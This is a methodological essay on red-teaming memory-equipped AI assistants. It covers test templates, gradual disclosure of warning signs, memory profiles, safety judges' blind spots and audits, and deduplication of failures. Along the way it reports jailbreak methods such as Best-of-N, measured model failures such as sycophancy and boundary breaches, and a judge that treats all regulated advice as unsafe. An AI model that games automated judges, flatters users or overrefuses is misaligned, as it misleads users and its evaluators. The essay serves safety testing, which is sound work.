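A template with three slots and ten values per slot gives $10^3 = 1{,}000$ prompts. If the software fills the slots at random, 1,000 tests cover about 63% of the prompts, and covering all of them takes about 7,500 tests on average, after which every test repeats an earlier prompt.

The team would still know nothing about a failure that depends on a fourth attribute, such as pregnancy. It also would not know what happens when a user says in March that she has stopped taking a blood thinner and in May that she takes it every morning. The tests would also leave out gradual changes, such as jokes about tiredness that turn into hints of despair over twenty turns.

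The number of possible histories grows quickly as slots are added. With $v$ values for each of $k$ attributes, and $s$ sessions in which any attribute can change, there are $v^{ks}$ histories. Three ten-valued attributes give a million histories over two sessions and $10^{15}$ over five.

Software testers handle this growth with covering arrays, sets of tests that include every combination of values for any $t$ factors. With three slots of ten values each, 100 well-chosen prompts include every pair of values. The reduction grows with the number of factors. In a tutorial from SBA Research (2019), 13 tests cover all 960 three-way settings of ten on/off switches, which have 1,024 combinations in total.

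Covering all pairs doesn't cover all triples. The 100 prompts contain only 100 of the 1,000 triples, so there is a one in ten chance that they include the particular triple that triggers a failure. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that a single value triggered about 40% of the failures in a web server, two values together another 30%, and three or fewer almost 90% in total. According to *Our Research Program*, from the US standards agency NIST, nearly all software failures in thousands of reports involved at most six variables. NIST argues that if no failure needs more than $t$ factors, covering all combinations of $t$ factors is in some sense equivalent to exhaustive testing.

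It isn't clear that this carries over to language models. The counts come from conventional software, where an input that triggers a failure usually does so every time. An assistant that fails in 40% of attempts will probably pass a test run only once. The array also covers only the factors that testers have listed. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), which concerns models that answer questions about images, notes that the guarantee depends on how testers divide the inputs into factors. If a team treats "user history" as one factor with ten values, covering all pairs tests only the combinations of user facts that appear in those ten histories.

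### The same facts, told at a different pace

Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, tested the effect of revealing warning signs gradually. They wrote a 21-turn conversation about everyday tasks and added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, such as poor sleep and withdrawal from friends. The signs came either all in the last message or one at a time, at turns 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. Mental health support workers decided how strong a response each of the nine scenarios needed, and a language model graded the reply at turn 21.

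| Model | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The support workers expected almost the same response in both versions. The researchers had edited the combined message to read naturally, but the effect remained in all six models when the combined message repeated the separate remarks word for word. A template that puts every fact in one message would therefore have missed many of these failures, especially in the four weaker models.

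The size of the gap depends on the grading standard. GPT-5.5 at least suggested support in 71% of the spread-out conversations, although rarely as firmly as the support workers wanted. Grading only the reply at turn 21 may also exaggerate the gap, since a model that suggested help at turn 11 and didn't repeat the suggestion would count as failing.

Results were much less consistent in shorter conversations. *DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) contains 195 everyday tasks of three or four turns, many with photographs. In one, the user cuts raw chicken on a board and later asks about preparing tomatoes on it. Merging all the user's messages into a single request changed the share of safe conversations by between −10.8 and +6.5 percentage points across 16 models, with an average of −1.2. Seven models improved and nine got worse. Merging also removes the assistant's chance to give a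 warning midway, so the experiment changes more than the pace.

Testers therefore can't assume that one format is always harder. They can vary the number of turns, as *CompanionSafe* (2026) does by generating 1,300 dialogues separately at one, three, five and seven turns.

### Pasted summaries and histories built through real turns

The easiest way to test an assistant with memory is to paste in a profile such as "Maria, 34, nut allergy, lives with her sister". This tests whether the assistant uses a correct memory, but not whether it would have created that memory from a real conversation.

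Several kinds of failure occur only when the assistant has built the conversation history itself. It might record a user's allergy as a dislike, keep an address after agreeing to delete it, or merge the facts of two people who share a tablet. Its own replies can also cause later failures. If it promised in one session to keep a secret, it may act as if bound by that promise when the user is in danger.

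A summary may remove the details that lead to such failures. *Tailored to you* (2026) uses a memory prompt to collect granular facts about the user and produce a "factual, neutral summary" of the conversation, then merges the result with the previous summary. The summariser may keep a contradiction between two sessions or resolve it, and a neutral account will probably omit the user's growing impatience.

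*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared summaries of real conversations with the full histories. For about two weeks, 38 US students used a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini, making an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts in which members of an online forum had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a student's full history, or with a memory profile that summarized that history. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

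Memory profiles raised the estimated rate of sycophancy by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. Full histories raised it by only 12, 2 and 4 points. For Llama 4 Scout, full histories raised the rate by 25 points, while profiles didn't change it significantly. Neither changed the rate significantly for GPT 5.1. A team that used only profiles would have missed the increase in Llama, and one that used only full histories would have seen little of the increase in Claude.

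The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may explain part of their effect. The full histories also contained GPT 4.1 Mini's replies, so the other four models were given another assistant's side of the conversation. A pasted transcript is closer to real use than a summary, but the tested assistant still hasn't taken part in the conversation.

Using a summary or excerpt of a conversation history is reasonable for the many purposes that only require matching average answer quality, but a rare safety failure may depend on the one sentence that the shortened history leaves out. *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?* (2026) found that the most relevant 5% of a history produced answers about as good as those from the full text, as did a model-written summary of the same size. However, the retrieval method missed the evidence for 39% of the questions.

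Replaying old conversations has a similar weakness. *AMemGym* (2026) compared live conversations with replays of conversations GPT-4.1 had produced. The replays were a fair guide for comparing language models, with some exceptions, but could mislead developers about memory settings. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) edits a model's earlier replies while keeping the user's messages fixed. This can isolate the effect of those replies, but the paper notes that it doesn't estimate what would happen if users reacted to the change.

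Some controlled designs let the assistant build part or all of the history. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) supplies existing dialogues but lets the agent write and retrieve its own memories, then compares its answers to the same harmful requests with and without those memories. *EvalMem* (2026) fixes the facts and the final questions but runs each conversation live, requiring the simulated user to mention every required fact. It asks the final questions through a read-only channel so that testing doesn't alter the memory.

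### Chat formats and the variety of replies

"Template" also refers to the markers that software places around each message to show whether the user or the assistant is speaking. These markers can narrow the range of what a model writes. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five instruction-tuned models the same tasks with and without the full chat format. When asked 1,024 times for a random news item, a model wrote about many topics without the format but mostly about science with it.

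Across nine tasks and five models, the plain instruction produced more varied output than the chat format in 41 of 45 comparisons. When Qwen2.5-7B completed short stories, the average distance between the meanings of its answers was 0.374 with the plain instruction and 0.176 with the chat format. Simple text labels for the speakers also reduced variety, and a high temperature didn't remove the effect. The reported scores for the travel and book tasks are above 1, although the paper's formula cannot exceed 1, so the direction of those differences is more trustworthy than their size.

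Testers who use a chat model to write personas or messages may therefore lose variety before they choose any slots. They should normally keep the chat format for the assistant being tested, since real users interact with it in that format.

Varying the instructions may reveal some of the failures that a fixed template misses. In *LLM-Based Robustness Testing of Microservice Applications* (2026), a study of tests for web services, one model with several prompt strategies triggered all 14 known failure modes of one system, while three models with the best single strategy triggered only 64%. This is one result from ordinary software, but it suggests that a team should try new templates before adding more models.

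### What a fixed template measures well

With a fixed template, every model receives the same messages, so differences in the results can't come from differences in what the user said. Peart and colleagues used a script for this reason, but this meant their simulated user couldn't answer when a model asked how the user was.

A template also defines a population of inputs, which allows precise estimates of very low failure rates. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) turned school mathematics problems into nine templates with slots for names and numbers, each with about 100,000 versions. A model failed on a version if a majority vote over several of its answers was wrong.

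Random sampling is expensive at such low rates. For a failure rate $p$, a standard error of $\varepsilon$ requires about $p/\varepsilon^2$ tests. If $p$ is 1 in 100,000 and $\varepsilon$ is 1 in a million, that is 10 million tests. Kim and colleagues reduced the cost by learning which slot values caused failures and testing those more often. For test number $i$, let $f_i$ be 1 if the model fails and 0 if not, and let the weight $w_i$ be the prompt's probability under uniform sampling divided by its probability under the new sampling. After $n$ tests, the estimated failure rate is

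$$\hat{p} = \frac{w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_n f_n}{n}$$

The method gives small weights to prompts it oversampled, so failures on them don't inflate the estimate. It needed up to 156 times fewer tests than uniform sampling for the same precision, though most savings were far smaller. On one template, it could distinguish a failure rate of 0.0254% for gpt-oss-20b from 0.0614% for a Qwen model.

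These figures are precise only for the chosen template and its slot values. With the same voting rule, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite failed on 0.0328% of prompts from one school mathematics template and 2.59% from another, about 79 times the rate. On a third template, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. If the list of values had omitted 2/7, the estimate would have excluded most of those failures, and the confidence interval would not have reflected the omission.

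The uniform distribution also differs from the operational profile (the distribution of inputs in real use), and most users see one answer rather than a majority vote. A safety team could still use the method to check whether a new version of the assistant ignores a stored allergy more often than the old one, because both versions would get the same family of prompts.

### Changing only the template

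To test whether the template caused a plateau, a team can change only the template and keep the personas, assistant, judge and deduplication rule constant. Peart and colleagues similarly recommend holding the content of a disclosure fixed and varying its delivery. The same facts might appear in one message or over twenty turns, in a pasted profile or in earlier sessions, before or after the risky request. Rewording a sentence is also worth trying, but it leaves most of the template unchanged.

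Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to this in *The Slow Drift of Support*. They created 50 fictional patients and tested three models with each, in conversations of up to 20 turns. The simulated patient either followed a fixed plan of slowly increasing pressure or adapted to the model's last reply. The model crossed a professional boundary in 87.3% of conversations with the fixed plan and 88% of those where the patient adapted.

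The failures themselves were less alike. The first breach came on average at turn 9.21 with the fixed plan and turn 4.64 with the adaptive one. For a given patient, the fixed plan usually produced more kinds of failure, while the adaptive plan tended to push the model towards a single kind. With patients who had delusions or paranoia, the adaptive plan made the model endorse harmful beliefs far more often. Comparing only overall rates would have missed these differences. The experiment ended each conversation at the first breach, so it couldn't record any later failures.

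The team should therefore compare the sets of distinct failures, and run the original template twice to measure how much the sets differ by chance. If a failure has a 1% chance of appearing per test, there is a 46% chance that only one of two 100-test runs with the same template will find it. With 500 tests per run, that chance falls to about 1%.

Suppose two runs of the original template each find 30 distinct failures, and 28 of them are the same. A new template also finds 30, but shares only 17 with the first run. The new template therefore adds 13 failures to those from the first run, while rerunning the original adds only 2. This is strong evidence that the old curve had flattened at the limit of what the original template could find. Comparing the heights of the curves would not have revealed this, because both templates found 30 failures per run.

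Long conversations cost more to run and give the assistant more chances to fail. A fair comparison should therefore report failures per conversation and per turn, and the judge should review the same parts of each conversation. If none of the new templates adds failures, the template features that the team varied are less likely to be the cause of the plateau. However, the same result could occur if the judge misses the new failures along with the old ones.

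## Safety judges that miss whole kinds of failure

New personas and templates can't raise a discovery curve if the judge marks the failures they provoke as safe. Testers rely on automated judges because they can't read tens of thousands of conversations. A judge can miss every kind of failure equally often, miss one kind almost always, or flag replies that are harmless. These errors affect the curve very differently.

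### How each error changes the curve

In the invented example, the generator and template reach 60 of the assistant's 100 failures. Suppose each of the 60 occurs in 1% of tests and the deduplication rule counts them all separately. With a perfect judge, the expected number of distinct failures found after $n$ tests is $60(1-0.99^n)$.

Suppose the judge skims long transcripts and misses a quarter of the cases of every kind of failure. The chance that a test reveals any given kind falls to 0.75%, so the curve rises more slowly but still approaches 60. If a judge catches a fraction $j$ of every kind of failure, the team needs about $1/j$ times as many tests to reach the same height, which here means about a third more.

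Another judge catches every case of 45 kinds of failure and misses every case of the other 15, such as the almond recipe for the user with a nut allergy. Its discovery curve stops at 45 however long testing continues. Both judges catch 75% of failing replies, so they would get the same overall score in a validation study, even though only the second misses some kinds entirely.

A judge may also flag a reply that mentions almonds only to warn the user about them. Suppose it catches all 60 failures but raises a false alarm in 1% of tests, and each false alarm counts as a new failure. After $n$ tests, the false alarms add $0.01n$ to the curve.

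| Tests run | No errors | Misses 25% of cases of every failure | Always misses 15 failures | False alarm in 1% of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38.0 | 31.7 | 28.5 | 39.0 |
| 200 | 52.0 | 46.7 | 39.0 | 54.0 |
| 500 | 59.6 | 58.6 | 44.7 | 64.6 |
| 1,000 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 45.0 | 70.0 |

In the last column, the curve is still rising after 1,000 tests, so the false alarms hide a real plateau. In practice, many false alarms resemble one another, so a deduplication rule would merge some of them and new false alarms would eventually become less frequent too.

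### False alarms in studies of judges

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) examined judges under the conditions that red teaming creates. The study put 100 harmful requests, chosen at random from the standard test set HarmBench, to four open-weight models using five attack methods. These included repeating the plain request, having a second model rewrite it, and adding strings of characters chosen by an optimisation program. An automated judge called StrongREJECT screened the responses, and people then rated 6,642 of those it had flagged on a scale from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), where 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers rated 2,370 themselves and hired labellers for the rest. When they rechecked 90 of the hired labellers' ratings, they agreed with 95% of them on whether the response was harmful.

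Only 1,437 of the flagged responses, or 22%, were harmful according to these ratings. The study then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the responses, half of them harmful, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. It looked at three kinds of change:

- **Attack.** On responses from Llama-3.1-8B, the score of a judge called JailJudge ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack. This score is the chance that the judge ranks a random harmful response above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.
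- **Model.** With plain requests, HarmBench's own classifier was right about 45% of the responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters.
- **Data.** Some requests produced responses that were much harder to judge. Keeping only the 41 easiest requests raised the judges' average accuracy to 70%, from 57% or 53% (the paper gives both figures).

These accuracies are for difficult cases, because StrongREJECT had already removed most of the obvious refusals. The judges would probably do much better on a full set of responses. The study is good evidence about false alarms, but it can't show what kinds of failure StrongREJECT missed, because nobody rated the responses that StrongREJECT had passed.

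False alarms matter more as the number of attempts grows. One of the attacks, Best-of-N, makes small random changes to a request and tries up to 10,000 versions, which gives the judge up to 10,000 chances to flag something harmless. In one comparison, Best-of-N looked like the most successful attack, but it came last after a correction for false alarms.

The choice of judge alone can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, used three small language models to judge the same attack and got success rates between 6% and 88%. In one of their examples, a model was asked how to mine cryptocurrency on hacked devices and instead explained how to investigate a compromised wallet, but a judge still counted the attack as successful.

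*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) is closer to the running example because it concerns agents with memory. People checked the judge's verdicts on 855 pairs of replies, each with one reply written with memory and one without. The judge caught at least 95% of the failures people identified, but only 50% to 69% of its flags were correct. A team using this judge would miss few failures, at least on these tasks, but would need to read the flagged cases before counting them.

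### Misses concentrated in one kind of failure

Some judges mostly miss failures. Mitra (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, checked 50 responses scored by a judge that looked for refusal phrases and estimated that the judge misclassified about 12%. The paper reports missed failures but no false alarms.

An overall rate like this doesn't show whether the misses are spread evenly. *YouthSafe* (2025) breaks them down into eleven categories of risk to young people. In one category, existing safeguards missed between 57% and 100% of unsafe responses, while a model built for these risks missed 17%. A safeguard that misses 100% of a category would remove that category from a discovery curve, while one that misses 57% would only slow the discovery of the category's failures, unless there are some types it never catches.

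*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, May 2026) compared explicit harm with the kind of advice a personal assistant might give. The study used 300 queries that asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance or for automated decisions about people, and 56 about violence, crime, self-harm and similar subjects. GPT-4o mini answered them all. Six language models then judged each answer on six yes-or-no criteria, including whether it was safe, whether it was helpful and whether it gave enough warnings.

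The researchers measured agreement between the judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha for whether English answers were safe was 0.60 on the explicit-harm queries and −0.04 on the advice queries. The judges gave the same answer about 74% of the time on the advice queries, which is about how often two judges would agree if each said "safe" at random 85% of the time.

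Much of the disagreement may come from one judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the advice unsafe because it applied a different standard, under which a language model shouldn't give advice in regulated fields at all. These labels weren't careless mistakes, but if one team used Haiku and another used one of the other judges on the same transcripts, they would get very different discovery curves.

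The study had no human labels, so it could measure the judges' consistency but not their accuracy. If two judges disagree, at least one is wrong by any single standard, but the results don't show which. The comparison favours the explicit-harm queries, because GPT-4o mini mostly answered them with refusals or standard disclaimers, which are easy to label. The comparison supports the claim that judges are less reliable on regulated advice, but it probably exaggerates the difference.

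Vishnubhotla and colleagues also read some of the verdicts from one judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. It often failed to flag answers that lacked a warning, such as a confident prediction of someone's credit score with no caveat, although it was instructed to check for this. In one case it labelled an English answer safe but the Hindi translation unsafe for lack of warnings. In general, it was better at recognising appropriate content than at noticing what was missing. That weakness matters for an assistant with memory, because when the assistant suggests a recipe without accounting for a user's stored allergy, the recipe itself contains no error for the judge to find.

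### Replies that are harmful only to this user

Even a good judge can't recognise some failures from the reply alone. For example, an almond recipe is harmless to most people but dangerous to a user whose profile lists an almond allergy. Other failures depend on earlier sessions. A reply that correctly repeats a user's address looks fine unless the judge has seen the user ask the assistant to forget it.

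Several experiments have tested how much a user's profile matters when judging safety. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for safety standards that depend on the user and found that 18 widely used models failed to meet them. That study tested the models that write the replies. The most direct way to test a judge is to have it score the same replies with and without the user's profile.

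*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) tested whether a judge rates advice differently when it is given a profile of the user. The advice was on health and money and came from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People who reported professional experience in these fields wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. OpenAI's o3 rated each reply with and without the profile, from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). With the profile, the typical score for highly vulnerable users fell from 5 to 3. For users with low vulnerability it stayed at 5 or rose to 6, so the profile didn't make the judge harsher for all users.

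Kempermann and colleagues tried adding one, three or five facts about the user to the user's message, chosen either because professionals considered them important or because ordinary users said they would mention them. Neither choice fully closed the gap between the scores with and without the profile. The researchers didn't check the judge against human ratings, and they advise against relying on the exact size of the gap.

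*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) repeated the comparison with real users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who donated their ChatGPT histories. For 5,657 health conversations, the researchers could build a profile from what the user had said in earlier conversations. A Gemini model rated each conversation from 1 to 7 with and without this profile, and a rating of 3 or less counted as high-risk.

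With the profile, the judge changed about a quarter of its low-risk ratings to high-risk (25.2% to 26.3%, depending on the country), but only 5.6% to 9.9% of its high-risk ratings to low-risk. In India, the share of conversations rated high-risk rose from 29.3% to 44.4%. If the ratings with the profile are right, the judge missed about 40% of the high-risk conversations there without it.

The changes were largest for topics that had looked fairly safe. The high-risk share of conversations about fitness and lifestyle rose from 27.6–38.0% to 54.8–68.0%. Exercise or fasting may be fine for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone recovering from surgery or with a history of an eating disorder. Questions about symptoms and existing conditions changed less, because the judge had already rated many of those conversations as high-risk. So without the profile, the judge mainly misses particular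 kinds of failure, the kind of error that lowers a curve's ceiling.

The estimate of a quarter still depends on an automated judge. One of the researchers read 128 conversations that the judge had rated high-risk without being given the profile and found a concrete problem in every one. No one did a similar check of the conversations that the judge rated high-risk only when given the profile, and a list of someone's illnesses may make the judge too cautious.

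Other judges may make the opposite mistake and ignore the profile. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested whether extra information or a different definition of safety changed 13 judges' verdicts. Explanations of slang and events from after July 2024 modestly improved the judges' average performance, though some judges barely improved. When the researchers changed the definition of safety so that more than 15% of verdicts should have changed, only about 5% did. Presenting the same task as sorting texts into "1" and "2", with no mention of safety, more than doubled the number of changed verdicts. The judges could evidently follow the new definitions but often used the standards they had learned in training instead.

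That study used background facts and safety policies, not user profiles, so it doesn't show that judges ignore allergies, but it does suggest that a team should test whether its judge uses the profile. The team can submit the same almond recipe twice, once with the allergy in the profile and once without. If the verdict stays the same, adding the profile to the judge's prompt hasn't helped it catch that failure. The team can repeat this test for other stored facts, and can test whole conversations by planting known failures among real transcripts.

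### When verdicts steer the search

A blind spot does more damage if the testing system uses the judge's verdicts to choose its next tests. Many systems do this, including the attacker in Tava's experiment. Failures that the judge misses earn no reward, so the search moves away from the inputs that cause them.

Suppose half of the first round's tests concern recipes and half shared tablets, and the assistant fails 20% of each. The judge flags every recipe failure but only 10% of the shared-tablet failures. If the system then divides each later round's tests in proportion to the failures flagged in the previous round, the results are as follows.

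| Round | Tests about shared tablets | Tests flagged as failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 9.1% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 19.8% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 20.0% |

By the third round, the chance of finding any particular shared-tablet failure has fallen to about one five-hundredth of what it would be with an accurate judge and an even split of tests. The judge's misses account for a factor of 10, and the shift in tests for a factor of 50. In the formula, the blind spot has lowered $g_i$ as well as $j_i$. Replacing the judge at this stage would recover little, because hardly any new transcripts involve shared tablets. Meanwhile, the share of flagged tests nearly doubles, so the system appears to be getting better at finding failures.

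Real search systems usually reallocate tests more gently than this, and many include some random exploration. A team can limit the damage by allocating a fixed share of tests without using earlier verdicts. If it divides 10% of every round equally between the two subjects, shared tablets always get at least 5% of the tests.

Searches can also drift towards false alarms, though the evidence for this is less clear. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tracked several attacks during optimisation and found that neither human ratings of harm nor the judges' scores rose consistently. The optimisation may therefore have been following noise instead of exploiting the judge.

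### Adding more judges

Judges tend to miss the same cases, so a panel of them catches fewer failures than it would if their misses were independent. If three judges each missed 10% of failures independently, only 0.1% of failures would get past all three.

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) tested a judge called Jev on 267 responses that people had labelled harmful. Jev confidently passed 30 of them as safe. Another judge, Llama-Guard-3, also missed 15 of those 30, so flagging everything that either judge caught would not catch those 15. If the two judges' errors were independent, they would have shared only about 3 misses. A third judge, WildGuard, missed 16 of the 30. An updated version of Jev still had 29 confident misses.

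Statisticians can express shared errors as an effective number of judges. If $k$ judges have an average correlation $\rho$ between their errors, their combined votes are worth about as much as

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.18. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item in total. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than 2.6.

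*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth only 3.51 independent ones. Using different models made the judges' errors a little less correlated. The errors of two judges that differed only in their training seed had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. These results didn't come from safety verdicts, so the exact values may not carry over. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* also found shared errors among safety judges, which sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the responses to a request and were consistently wrong about them.

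The rule for combining judges' votes also affects which failures a panel misses. A majority vote removes many of one judge's isolated mistakes, but it can discard a correct flag from the only judge that recognises a failure. Flagging everything that any judge flags keeps those correct flags, but also every judge's false alarms. Neither rule helps if no judge has the information needed to recognise the failure. Nine judges that read only the reply will all pass the almond recipe, so giving one of them the user's profile and earlier sessions is likely to help more than adding a tenth judge.

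### Auditing the transcripts that passed

People usually check the cases that a judge has flagged. This measures false alarms but not misses, which are all among the transcripts the judge passed. To find them, someone has to read those transcripts. Reviewers also need the profile and the earlier sessions, or they will miss the same kinds of failure as the judge.

The simplest audit is a random sample of the passes. If a fraction $q$ of all passes are really failures, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen passes contain none is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound after an audit that finds no misses:

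$$q_{\text{upper}} = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 reviewed passes, the bound is 0.99%, which allows about 1,000 missed cases among 100,000 passes. Ruling out as many as 100 would take about 3,000 reviews, and ruling out as many as 10 would take about 26,000. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every failure they read. If they catch only 80%, the bound after 300 reviews rises to about 1.24%, or 1,240 cases.

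The bound also counts cases, not distinct failures. A thousand missed cases might all be instances of one failure, or they might include hundreds of different failures that would each add a step to the curve.

Even so, a small random audit of the passes can reveal common failures that the judge misses, though it is poor at detecting rare ones. In the example above, the judge always misses 15 failures that each occur in 1% of tests, so about 14% of the passes contain at least one of them. Reading 20 random passes would give a 95% chance of finding one. If each failure occurred in only 1 test in 10,000, about 150 of 100,000 passes would contain a missed failure, and reading 300 random passes would give only a 36% chance of finding any.

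Stratified sampling, which divides the passes into groups and samples each separately, can improve the odds of finding misses where a team suspects a blind spot. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 passes involve a shared tablet. A random sample of 300 would include only about 6 of them, and finding no misses in those 6 would still allow a miss rate of up to 39% in that group. Reviewing 100 of them and finding no misses would lower the bound to about 3%, or 59 cases. But this would leave only 200 reviews for the other 98,000 passes. Finding no misses there would still allow about 1,460 missed cases, more than the simple random sample allowed for the whole set.

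The team also has to weight the groups by size when it combines the results. If 10 of the 100 shared-tablet transcripts are failures and none of the other 200 are, the overall estimate is $0.02 \times 10\% + 0.98 \times 0\% = 0.2\%$, or 200 missed cases. Dividing 10 by 300 would give 3.3%, or more than 3,000 missed cases.

Useful groups include conversations that depend on stored facts, passes that the judge was unsure about, and passes on which a panel disagreed. A team should also review confident and unanimous passes, because Jev's 30 misses were confident and a kind of failure that every judge misses will pass unanimously. If verdicts guided the search, the audit should also sample the early rounds separately, since those may contain most of the transcripts from regions that the search later abandoned.

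When reviewers find a miss, the team can correct the judge and run it again on all the stored transcripts. This is usually much cheaper than running new conversations, and it produces a new discovery curve for the same tests. In the example, a corrected judge would raise the plateau from 45 to 60 without any new tests. If people confirm that the extra failures are real, the judge's misses caused at least part of the old plateau. If the curve barely changes, the judge may still miss failures that the reviewers didn't find, particularly rare ones.

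## Deduplication rules and the number of distinct failures

A failure that the judge flags may still not raise the discovery curve. In the invented example, the deduplication rule sorted the 45 flagged failures into 30 classes, so the curve levelled off at 30. That rule undercounts because it merges different failures. A rule can also overcount by treating reworded versions of one failure as new, which keeps the curve rising after testers have stopped finding anything different.

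Suppose ten conversations with the assistant end in failure, in the order shown below. A program measures the distance between failures on a scale from 0 to 1 and puts them in the same class if they are closer than a threshold. The last three columns give the number of classes so far at three thresholds.

| | Failing conversation | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suggests almond biscuits despite a nut allergy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
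| 2 | Suggests almond cake despite a nut allergy | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Repeats an address it agreed to delete | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | Suggests walnut salad despite a nut allergy | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | Suggests grapefruit juice to a user on a statin that interacts with it | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | Suggests almond biscuits again | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | Tells one user of a shared tablet about another's appointment | 6 | 4 | 2 |
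| 8 | Repeats a phone number it agreed to delete | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| 9 | Suggests grapefruit marmalade to the user on the statin | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | Suggests cashew curry despite a nut allergy | 9 | 4 | 2 |

At a threshold of 0.1, the count reaches nine and is still rising at the end, mostly because the recipes differ. At 0.3 it stops at four: ignoring an allergy, ignoring a medicine, repeating deleted information and confusing two users. At 0.6 it stays at two, roughly food and privacy, from the third conversation on. The assistant, the tests and the judge are the same in all three columns, so only the threshold explains why one curve rises and another is flat.

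### Fixed lists of categories

The simplest rule assigns each failure to a category on a fixed list. With six categories, the curve cannot rise above six, and adding an "other" category raises that limit only to seven.

Wei and colleagues use a coverage score of this kind for their automated red-teaming system. For $k$ categories, the score is

$$C = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if at least one prompt produces a reply that scores above the detection threshold for category $j$, and 0 otherwise. Versions of the system that found 47, 49 and 52 vulnerabilities all covered six categories out of six, so the score didn't register the extra vulnerabilities.

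The main run found between 5 and 11 vulnerabilities in each category. If its 47 vulnerabilities had appeared in random order, the first ten would have covered an average of 5.1 categories and the first twenty an average of 5.9. A team counting only categories would have seen an almost complete plateau with 27 vulnerabilities still to be found.

Category counts are still useful for noticing that a search has narrowed. When Wei and colleagues removed the requirement to cover all the categories, the system found 44 vulnerabilities, nearly as many as the 47 it found before, but in only two categories. They report both the vulnerability count and the category count, which is better than reporting either alone. However, the paper gives no rule for deciding when two vulnerabilities are the same, so readers can't tell how much the figure of 47 depends on that decision.

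### Clusters of similar text

A team can avoid fixing the list in advance by clustering the failures by their embeddings, which are vectors that represent text, much as Mehri and colleagues grouped users' behaviour. The result depends first on which text the team embeds. In *PROBELLM*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a failure case, which is one wrong answer, from a failure mode, which is a recurring pattern of wrong answers with a common mechanism. They argue that embedding the prompt alone groups failures by topic and so mixes different mechanisms. Their system therefore has a language model describe how each answer went wrong, and embeds that description together with the question.

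For the assistant with memory, embedding only the user's message could put every request for dinner ideas in one cluster. A reply that ignores an allergy and a reply that reveals a sister's illness would then count as the same failure.

The distance threshold matters at least as much. *GPTrace* (Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues, 2026) embeds crash reports and identifies the threshold as the main parameter affecting its clusters. The system tries many thresholds, keeps the groupings that score well on two measures of cluster quality, and selects the one with the fewest clusters.

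A loose threshold can also make a curve flatten over time. Each cluster covers a region of the space of possible failures, so as clusters multiply, a new failure becomes more likely to fall in a region already covered. If a failure can join a cluster by resembling any one member, each addition also expands the region the cluster covers. For example, a nut recipe for an allergic user resembles a nut recipe for the user's allergic sister, which resembles a reply that tells a stranger about the sister's allergy. All three could end up in one cluster, although the first and last have little in common.

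Deduplication needs a separate rule for isolated failures. Both systems use HDBSCAN, a clustering program that can label isolated points as noise. Herter and colleagues count each of these points as a separate cluster, while Huang and colleagues count only recurring patterns as failure modes. With 10 clusters and 15 isolated failures, the first approach gives 25 distinct failures and the second gives 10. Leaving out isolated failures means that a rare failure isn't counted until it recurs. For a failure with a 1 in 1,000 chance per test, the average wait before it is counted rises from 1,000 tests to at least 2,000. Estimates of undiscovered failures also depend on singletons, which are failures seen in exactly one test, and leaving out isolated failures removes most of them.

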